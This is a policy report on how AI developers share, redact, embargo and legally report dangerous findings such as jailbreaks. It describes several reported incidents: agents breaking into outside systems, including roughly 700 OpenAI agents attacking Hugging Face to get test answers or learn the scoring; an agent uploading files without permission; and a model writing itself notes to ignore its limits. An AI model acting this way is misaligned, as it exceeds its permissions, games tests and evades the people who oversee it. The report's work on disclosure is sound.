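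The team followed the practice of software security and kept the finding quiet until the fixes were ready. One member, Jacob Beal, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided to include people who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy would keep little from them. The team worked with DNA companies and screening-software makers first, and informed a few trusted contacts in government. Around July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members.

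The technical work went much faster than the decision about what to publish. In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what the paper should contain. Some experts urged the team to be fully open, while others argued that nobody should ever share such information.

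Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, explained in the same podcast how the team eventually chose what to withhold. For each kind of data, they asked what an attacker could do with it and how much it would add to what was already public. This let them publish more than they otherwise would have. They restricted three kinds of material, listed here in rising order of concern: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the software that produced them.

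IBBIS now controls access to this material. Applicants state their identity, their affiliation and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. Alexanian said that rejected applicants will receive the reasons and can reply. The scheme also allows material to be released when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently.

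These arrangements settle many of the questions that were open in 2012, such as who judges applications and who pays. Microsoft's description does not mention export rules, which were an obstacle for the bird flu papers. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Alexanian was still calling the scheme a pilot when the paper appeared, so the published accounts cover its design more fully than its performance.

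The study also had two public versions. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, came out in December 2024, and Alexanian said the team restored a lot of information in the final paper. Adding details creates no combined-redaction problem as long as the team is happy for the public to have everything in both versions. Removing a detail from the later version would have achieved little, because readers could still find it in the earlier one.

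All the sensitive data came from one project, so a single gatekeeper was easy to arrange. If three AI developers each controlled access to their own copy of a finding, a dishonest applicant rejected by one could try the next. If each gatekeeper wrongly approved 5% of such applicants, independently of the others, an applicant who tried all three would succeed 14% of the time. Organisations with overlapping findings should use one gatekeeper, or at least share their lists of rejected applicants.

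Less dangerous material may need only a lighter version of this scheme. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* offers a database of 1,196 models that omits information about their safeguards. Researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request the omitted information by email.

### Legal grounds for redaction

The law now requires developers to publish some safety documents and limits what they can redact. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, permits redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

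The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is less detailed on this point. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models when this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

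The table applies both sets of grounds to some typical details. It is an interpretation, not an official ruling.

| Detail | Ground under SB 53 | Ground under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a working jailbreak | Public safety or cybersecurity | Would weaken safeguards |
| Design of a company's filter | Trade secrets or cybersecurity | Would weaken safeguards, or commercially sensitive |
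| A model's dangerous answer about biology | Public safety | No exact match, though a summary would normally omit it |
| An embarrassing but harmless test result | None | None, unless it is commercially sensitive |

Trade secrets make it harder for several companies to withhold the same details. One company may keep the design of a filter secret, while another has already published a paper about a similar one. To deal with this, every holder could remove everything on a shared safety list, and each company could add a commercial list of its own. A company could then remove something for commercial reasons without claiming that it was dangerous.

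The duty to explain a redaction can also help an attacker. If one company writes that it has removed "the method used to get past the input filter" and another has left part of that method in, an attacker can use the first company's explanation to find the passage in the second company's text. Holders therefore need to agree on the explanations as well as the cuts. A developer that publishes in both California and Europe should also compare its two versions, or use one text that satisfies both sets of rules.

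### Who checks the redactions?

The public can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or just awkward for the company, so somebody independent has to read the full text. Peer review of the DNA-screening study is an example. The team had withheld some sensitive details and explained why, but the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of them. Horvitz said in the Microsoft podcast that this request led the team to devise the permanent access scheme. As a result, qualified researchers gained a way to obtain material that might otherwise have stayed with the team.

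Outsiders have also begun to check AI developers' own safety reports. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, and had access to information that the public version left out. Under Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026, outside reviewers in some circumstances see all or nearly all of a risk report and comment on it publicly. These reviewers can say whether the redacted passages support the public conclusions. But a developer that chooses its own reviewer may choose a sympathetic one, and the reviewer usually has to sign a secrecy agreement that limits what it can say about redactions it disagrees with.

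None of these checks would catch details that readers could recover by combining reports, because each reviewer sees only one organisation's work. For a joint finding, the holders could give all their public drafts to a specialist who has not seen the full versions and ask them to reconstruct the missing details. If the specialist succeeds, the holders have to cut more. A second person, who has seen everything, could then check that each cut is justified and that the remaining text is still accurate. This procedure is a proposal, and there appears to be no public example of competing AI developers using it.

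### A model redaction record

Holders can keep their versions consistent by attaching the same record of withheld details to each copy of a finding. The example below, also a proposal, combines the Forum's tiers, the Traffic Light Protocol and the grounds in SB 53. It concerns an invented jailbreak that got dangerous biological answers from two companies' models. The holders would mark the record itself AMBER+STRICT, because a list of hidden details is useful to an attacker, and publish only a general description of each cut and the reason for it. A holder would need the others' agreement to release anything early.

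| What is removed | Ground | Who may see it | When holders reconsider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the jailbreak | Public safety | Safeguards staff at affected developers and the coordinator (AMBER+STRICT) | When all affected developers have confirmed a fix, or after 12 months |
| The models' answers about biology | Public safety and national security | Named reviewers at a government laboratory (RED) | Once a year, with no automatic release |
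| Names of models that are still vulnerable | Cybersecurity | Affected developers and the coordinator (AMBER+STRICT) | When each developer confirms its fix |
| Design of one company's filter | Trade secrets | That company and an outside checker (RED) | When the company replaces the filter or publishes its design |

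## When should a shared finding be published, and what if it leaks?

Once holders have agreed what to withhold, they need a date for publishing the rest. Until then they are under an embargo, which CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* treats as an informal agreement among the participants in a case. The embargo covers both descriptions of the vulnerability and exploits for it, meaning code or text that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

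Publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw after an embargo expires usually does little damage, because users can install a fix. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may still be dangerous years later, so its holders need a separate agreement to keep the worst details private once the embargo no longer restricts publication.

### How a shared embargo works

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) is the security industry's general guide to cases involving many companies. CERT/CC's more formal Vultron protocol divides a case into defined states and lists the moves participants can make in each. Longpre and colleagues mention Vultron when discussing flaws that affect several AI systems at once, but there appears to be no public example of AI developers using it for a jailbreak.

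Under Vultron, one participant proposes an end date, and the embargo takes effect when the others accept. Any participant can later propose a different date, but the existing one stands until the others agree to change it.

Suppose three developers hold the same jailbreak and want embargoes of 30, 45 and 90 days. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that they accept the shortest, 30 days, and immediately consider the other two as possible extensions. If they can't agree on an extension, they still have the 30 days. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* explains that without such a rule, participants could keep proposing and rejecting dates and never have an embargo. CERT/CC also encourages vendors and coordinators to publish a default period in advance, so that negotiations have a starting point.

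When a coordinator discovers that two cases concern the same finding and merges them, the earlier embargo date applies to everyone unless the participants agree on a new one. This could surprise a developer that thought it had another two months, which is one more reason to match reports early.

The rule favours the holder in the greatest hurry, who may also have underestimated the danger the most. But it stops a slow company from using negotiations to postpone publication forever. For findings about weapons, developers could reduce the risk by agreeing on a longer default period before any of them has a particular finding.

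A company that joins an existing case should accept the embargo before it sees the details. It can ask for more time after joining. A coordinator can therefore describe a jailbreak in general terms, ask the company to accept the date, and only then send the working version.

According to CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, an embargo is meant to create a period in which nobody tells outsiders about the vulnerability, not to make everyone publish at the same minute. AI developers probably need closer coordination than that, because a reader can combine two differently redacted reports to recover what each one left out. They should agree on the text as well as the date.

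### What ends an embargo early?

CERT/CC's *Early Termination* gives three main reasons embargoes fail. People anywhere can find vulnerabilities and some of them won't cooperate, information sometimes leaks even from cooperative participants, and attackers don't follow the rules of disclosure. The first and third can end an embargo even if every participant keeps the secret.

Under Vultron, an embargo ends immediately if the vulnerability or a working exploit becomes public. Evidence that attackers are using the vulnerability is a strong reason to end the embargo, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Participants have more discretion if attackers only seem to know about the vulnerability.

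CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* also says participants shouldn't start a new embargo when the information or an exploit is already public. If three developers find a jailbreak posted on a popular forum, for example, they can't keep it secret, but they can still agree not to repeat its wording.

The agreement is informal, so a participant can also leave, and how the others should respond depends on why. If the developer has finished its repair and has nothing to add, the others can carry on. If it intends to publish next week, the embargo effectively ends then, and the others should use the remaining days to warn anyone who hasn't heard. A rule requiring a few days' notice before leaving would therefore be useful, even though it would be hard to enforce.

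### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known failure of a large embargo involved Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's private data. Google researchers reported the first of the flaws to chip makers in June 2017, and other teams found them independently. The flaws affected most modern computers, so chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had to prepare fixes. They planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

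The secret came out six days early. Linux developers work largely in public, and outsiders noticed them making unusual and urgent changes to the system. Speculation spread, the press reported on it, and the companies published on 3 January. Intel told Congress the following month that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials before the news broke. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news.

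The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of parties. Suppose each party has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the finding in any month, independently of the others. If *n* parties hold the finding for *t* months, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿᵗ.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 3 parties for seven months | 10% |
| 30 parties for seven months | 65% |
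| 3 parties for six months, then 30 for the last month | 21% |
| 30 parties for one month | 14% |

Each extra party that joins at the start of a seven-month embargo lowers the chance of keeping the secret by about 3.5%, which is why organisers want to tell smaller companies late. In the third row, waiting six months to tell 27 of the parties cuts the risk of a leak from 65% to 21%. But those 27 parties then have only a month to prepare, or less if someone else leaks first, and the harm falls on their customers, who had no part in the decision.

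A shorter embargo is better on both counts if the repairs can be done in time. Developers can often update a chatbot's filters faster than chip makers and operating-system developers can change millions of computers, so a jailbreak seldom needs a seven-month embargo.

The Linux changes have a parallel in AI. Outsiders can't see the code of a filter on a developer's servers, but they can see that the model has started refusing certain requests. Someone who compares answers before and after the change may work out which jailbreak the filter was meant to block, then try it on a competitor's model. Developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak should therefore release their repairs at roughly the same time, if none of them is under active attack.

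### What changes for AI findings?

A software embargo usually ends when enough vendors have a fix, but a dangerous AI finding may never have one. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a company that sells security services, made this point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have, he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish."

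Released model weights are the hardest case. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released weights for some of their models. If someone finds a jailbreak for one of them, the developer can improve the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. An embargo makes sense only if the jailbreak also works on models that developers can still repair, or if likely targets of an attack need time to prepare. Keeping the jailbreak secret may also achieve little, since a skilled user can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

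The table lists what holders could wait for in each case before publishing. Its entries are inferences, since no developer or coordinator appears to have published such a list.

| Finding | Why a complete fix may be impossible | What holders could wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a model on a developer's servers | A reworded version may still work | Most affected developers can block the known versions |
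| Dangerous capability | The model is working as designed | The developer has restricted access and the likely targets have received a warning |
| Weakness in released weights | Copies are beyond the developer's control | Other developers have repaired models with the same weakness |
| Unsafe behaviour | The cause may be unknown | The developer has contained the system and told anyone it harmed |

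### Fixed dates or conditions?

Many security researchers publish after 90 days whether or not the vendor has finished its repair. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of flaws in servers that connect AI models to outside tools, followed this practice, giving maintainers 90 days from notification, or less if they acknowledged the problem sooner. Of its 68 reports, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo at the time of writing. The flaws were ordinary software flaws, so maintainers could repair them in the usual way.

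According to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*, FIRST does not recommend a set time for repairs but wants organisations to publish their timelines and thresholds for disclosure. A threshold might be a certain number of repaired products or evidence of an attack.

A fixed publication date is easy to check and prevents any company from delaying publication by working slowly, but it can arrive while users are still exposed. Waiting until a condition is met avoids that problem, though a badly chosen condition may take a very long time to be met. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of repairing a jailbreak within 45 days. All five will be ready by then only 33% of the time, while at least four will be ready 74% of the time. CERT/CC suggests waiting for a "reasonable quorum" of vendors, which limits how much one slow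 company can delay publication.

Waiting to publish a dangerous capability until it is fixed would mean never publishing it. Developers holding such a finding need a condition that someone can meet, such as having warned the main operators of power stations, and a date on which they will reconsider even if nobody has met the condition.

Holders could combine the two approaches by publishing in stages. On a fixed date, perhaps 45 days after the first warning, they would announce that a serious finding exists and describe it in general terms. They would release further details as developers confirmed repairs, and keep the most dangerous ones private for as long as necessary. A company that missed the deadline could not prevent the announcement, but the announcement would not give attackers a working jailbreak. Even a vague announcement may prompt people to search for the details, so the general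 description has to pass the same review as any other public text.

Extending the first date should require a specific reason, a new date and the other holders' agreement. If ten holders each have a 0.5% monthly chance of leaking and there is a 5% monthly chance that somebody else finds and publishes the jailbreak, an extra month carries a nearly 10% risk that it becomes public early. That risk may be worth accepting if the extra month lets a large developer finish a repair, but not if a company only wants more time to prepare its announcement.

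### If the finding leaks

CERT/CC advises vendors, coordinators and reporters to be ready to end an embargo at any moment and publish whatever advice they have. Even a short acknowledgement that a vendor is working on the problem helps the people who run the software decide what to do. Red Hat, a large supplier of Linux software, likewise ends an embargo if the issue leaks and discloses it publicly right away.

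If a finding leaks, its holders should first establish what has become known. If a journalist has learned only that several models share a weakness, the holders can confirm that they are investigating and make the general announcement earlier than planned. They have no reason to release the jailbreak itself. If part of the method has appeared, a detailed correction could reveal the rest, and even confirming a rumour would show attackers that it is worth pursuing. If the complete working version is public, keeping it secret no longer protects anyone, but repeating the text in an official report would still bring it to more people.

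In every case, the coordinator needs to tell all participants at once, including any developer that was due to hear later. Developers may then have to use a crude defence for a few days, such as a filter that blocks many harmless requests, while they work on a better one. They can prepare this filter and a short public statement at the start of the embargo, when they have more time to think.

CERT/CC observes that many leaks come from errors or misunderstandings, and it advises against punishing people who seem to have leaked. Punishment could discourage the next participant from admitting a mistake quickly, when the others most need to know. Independent discovery can also look exactly like a leak, so if an outsider publishes the jailbreak, the holders may never know whether someone told that person about it. The holders could still reasonably stop inviting a company that repeatedly and deliberately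 broke its promises.

### The SAFE draft

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies formed a week earlier after the breach of Hugging Face, proposed deadlines for incidents that involve AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for collecting incidents and near misses, warning affected organisations and looking for recurring failures. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal.

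According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission

Members would also report certain near misses. Krell expects these to be the most useful reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. Members would also preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and its permissions.

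The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that its environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report.

Cybersecurity Dive adds the deadline for customers and the exceptions to public reporting.

| Action | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
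| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

The private deadlines are much shorter than the public one, which suits cases where several companies have the same fault. If Anthropic had been under these rules when it found its test breaches on Friday 24 July, and the clock had started that day, its confidential report would have been due on 30 July, about when it went public anyway. The rules would have changed more for Google. Even if it heard from Irregular as late as 31 July, its public report would have been due by 30 August, 19 days before it confirmed the breaches. However, the exceptions might have allowed it to wait, and a reluctant company could dispute what "appropriate" means.

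SAFE would cover only some of the findings that developers need to coordinate on. Its reportable events are all things an AI system has done or nearly done. A universal jailbreak that a tester has found but nobody has misused would probably not qualify, and neither would a test result showing that a model can help with biological weapons.

The Linux Foundation wants independent governance, with representatives from across the AI industry and no single vendor in control of the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". SAFE would analyse the reports and could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. With more than 120 organisations in the alliance, it would also have to limit who sees the original reports. If each party had the 0.5% monthly chance of leaking used above, a secret shared with 120 parties would have a 45% chance of leaking within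 a month.

Both the Linux Foundation and Nvidia compare SAFE with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others in aviation report safety problems confidentially. The aviation system gives people a strong reason to come forward, because those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Axios found that SAFE has no formal protection of this kind, so the comparison is only partly apt. SAFE's backers are relying on the existing habit of sharing information in cybersecurity, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That may reflect which companies were involved, since a company whose model has just broken into a stranger's database has more to lose from reporting than one that sells security software.

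SAFE still appears to be a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments in early September, and no final version appears to have been published since. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) listed the same three companies and Meta as non-members. These are the four developers whose models broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

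Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, did not explain OpenAI's absence when Tech.eu asked. He said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, but it isn't known whether any of the four had applied. He also conceded that some members will always ask whether sharing is good for their own business. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so it could help connect the two if the Forum's confidentiality rules allow.

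Others want a body that companies can't decline to join. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), they proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry, keep a register of serious safety incidents and make them public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly show engineering mistakes, not an existential threat to humanity. His objection is more about how worried people should be than about whether companies should report incidents. Reporting engineering mistakes is still useful, because when one happens at a shared test provider, other clients can fix the problem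 once they hear about it.

### The Hugging Face reports

The July breach of Hugging Face led to the closest thing so far to a coordinated publication about an AI incident. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control) each released a report on what OpenAI's agents had done.

The first announcements were not coordinated, and could hardly have been. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It went public the next day. Hugging Face therefore had no known partner with whom to agree an embargo until four days after its own disclosure. An organisation under attack shouldn't have to wait for a partner before disclosing, because its users may need to protect themselves.

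OpenAI's statement of 21 July was quick, and the fuller reports followed 36 days later. This roughly matches the SAFE draft's pattern of an early factual notice followed by a more careful analysis. Publishing the three reports on the same day also let readers compare them before any one version became the accepted one.

METR described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. SiliconANGLE summarised the July account as two models escaping from a closed test. The two versions are compatible, since a developer can run many agents from one model, but a reader of the July account would not have guessed how many agents had cooperated.

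The accounts differ more clearly on the purpose of the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of OpenAI's July disclosure, the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Both aims may have played some part, but they suggest different precautions. If the agents were looking for answers, a developer should store the answers elsewhere, but this would not remove the reason for the attack if they were trying to learn about the scoring.

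Outside investigators can correct a developer's first impression only if they see enough of the evidence. OpenAI ran the agents, so it presumably held most of the records of their messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's records could help confirm which systems the agents reached, but not why. If all three reports relied mainly on OpenAI's records, their agreement on the basic facts is weaker evidence than if the investigators had gathered their records separately. The outside reports are still valuable because METR and Redwood could interpret the same messages differently from the company that trained the models.

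The METR findings also show that holders can publish useful details without explaining how a breach worked. Other developers can use the number of agents, the amount of communication and the apparent purpose, none of which helps an attacker get into Hugging Face. The technical route is a separate finding. The parties it affects include anyone who uses the same vulnerable software, and they need time to make repairs even when the public already knows about the breach.

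### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a standing process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, so that it would not have to decide from scratch after each incident. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases such as models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. At the same time, OpenAI released six reports on behaviour it had found during training or testing in recent months.

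In one case, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to create a source it could cite from a browser. In another, an unreleased research model wrote instructions into its notes to ignore its normal limits. Both incidents were far less severe than the Hugging Face breach, which is partly why they are worth publishing. Publishing them lets other developers check whether their models do something similar before it causes harm.

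The second case also fits more than one type of finding. OpenAI called the model's notes "jailbreak-like", and text that gets one model to ignore its limits might do the same to another. A developer that publishes a transcript as evidence of strange behaviour could therefore release a working jailbreak by accident. Before publishing, it could test the text on its other models and privately ask competitors to test it on theirs.

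OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine. Its framework doesn't fully meet that standard, because OpenAI still selects the cases. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework "a step in the right direction" but pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary. Readers also can't tell from six reports how common such behaviour is unless they know how many cases OpenAI examined and how many it decided not to publish.

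Su thought the framework could encourage other developers to do the same. No other large developer appears to have published an equivalent, although Anthropic has disclosed individual incidents in detail. A shared version would need common definitions. Google did not regard Gemini's three break-ins as misalignment, but they seem to fit OpenAI's category of models acting without authorisation. If each company uses its own definition, a developer that publishes many cases may just be looking harder than one that publishes none.

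## What does the law allow, and what does it require?

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements between developers to review findings together. Other laws require developers to report certain incidents to governments, sometimes before an embargo ends.

### Which agreements are risky?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means asking whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition.

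The ranking below is an inference from US guidance and lawyers' commentary, since no court has ruled on agreements about dangerous AI findings.

| Agreement | Possible effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a weakness | Little, if the report is purely technical | Low |
| Use the same severity scale | Could hold back rivals if a score decides who may release a model | Low, unless the score has such consequences |
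| Publish on the same date | Customers learn about a fault later | Low for a short embargo, higher for a long one |
| Delay a product | Customers have less to choose from | High |

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which is similar to sharing information about a weakness. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant sharing technical details, such as the signs of an attack, rather than prices, output, customers or business plans.

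A jailbreak report fits that description well, but a capability result for an unreleased model fits it less well because it is also commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum limits this problem by letting members use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards.

A severity scale is a joint technical standard, which companies often write. The antitrust risk rises if they also agree that a high score blocks a release, because whoever wrote the scale could then influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, makes this argument about shared capability thresholds.

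A common publication date affects what customers know. Someone choosing between two chatbots might choose differently if they knew that one had an unfixed weakness. A 30-day embargo is easy to justify if it gives both companies time to fix the weakness, but an embargo that lasts until both have launched their next product would be much harder to defend.

An agreement to delay a product limits what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint commitment to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Each company remains free to slow down on its own.

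A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents officials and courts from accepting less competition in exchange for other benefits.

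Developers handling a shared jailbreak could breach competition law without noticing. Two developers that release their new filters on the same day are coordinating a repair, but if they agree to keep both models offline until both filters are ready, they are also restricting supply. It would be legally safer for a coordinator to tell each developer about the danger and let it decide for itself whether to withdraw its model.

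### Do developers need an exemption?

Dario Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, Chris Lehane, head of global policy at OpenAI, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

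Amodei and Lehane may both have been right, because they were probably talking about different things. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) writes that Amodei asked for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such limits are the riskiest kind of agreement in the table. Lehane compared his company's talks to airlines helping each other with safety, which sounds more like sharing information about weaknesses.

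US officials were sceptical of an exemption but left room for cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal view that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that officials were considering whether to update the cyber guidance to cover AI and would meet any developer that asked. No developer had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

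Soon afterwards, the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, as Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They were asking for much more than a waiver for certain conversations.

*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Europe's top antitrust official raised concerns on 17 September about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline's view that competition mitigates risk gives little encouragement to companies that want to compete less. No European authority appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers since then.

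Companies have several possible sources of legal protection, though none was designed for dangerous AI findings and in force by November 2026.

| Option | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a described plan | It does not stop private lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and limited damages | It covers only certain joint ventures and standards bodies |
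| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Stronger protection for voluntary agreements that the President initiates | The Attorney General must approve the agreement, and the government must ordinarily publish it |
| Banks–Schiff proposal | An exemption for sharing some safety information | It is not law |

Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has used Section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. Section 708 would suit a standing agreement among developers better than a response to a single urgent jailbreak, because officials must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. Meetings are also normally public, although the government can close them for confidentiality or national defence.

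Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the exemption in the last row. It would cover information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Most findings that are dangerous fall under one of these subjects. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the Senate had not begun debating the bill by early November. If the bill fails, the exemption's supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress.

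The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about slowing the release of new capabilities, and most of them rejected an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies instead. If guidance is enough for that, it should also be enough for exchanging jailbreaks. But the Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and quoted them without names, so their answers are weak evidence of wider legal opinion.

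Guidance on cooperation between competitors is also out of date. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines, which dated from 2000. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

New guidance would help developers predict government action, but customers can also sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the subscribers cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public endorsements. The case could make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting with a competitor, even though it is not about sharing weaknesses and public support for an idea does not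 prove an agreement.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, normally because a law requires it. Incident response means urgently containing the damage and recovering from it.

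A developer whose model has broken into another company's database might shut the model down, report the breach to a regulator and warn competitors about the fault, all on the same day. Doing one of these does not remove the need to do the others. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory reporting, so a member that has warned the Forum still has to tell the government.

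The Forum wants legal duties to apply only to clearly defined, serious incidents, with near misses and early warnings left to voluntary channels. A narrow definition benefits its members, who would have to file the reports, but it would also spare regulators many trivial reports.

The Forum also warns against rules under which sharing triggers a duty to report. Suppose developer A tells developer B about a fault, and B searches its logs and finds a reportable incident. B has a reporting deadline it would have avoided by not looking. Excusing B from reporting would be a mistake, because the authority would never learn of a real incident. A fairer rule would count the deadline from when B confirms the incident, not when A's warning arrives.

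### What must developers report?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
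|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A similar list of critical safety incidents | A serious incident, including death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
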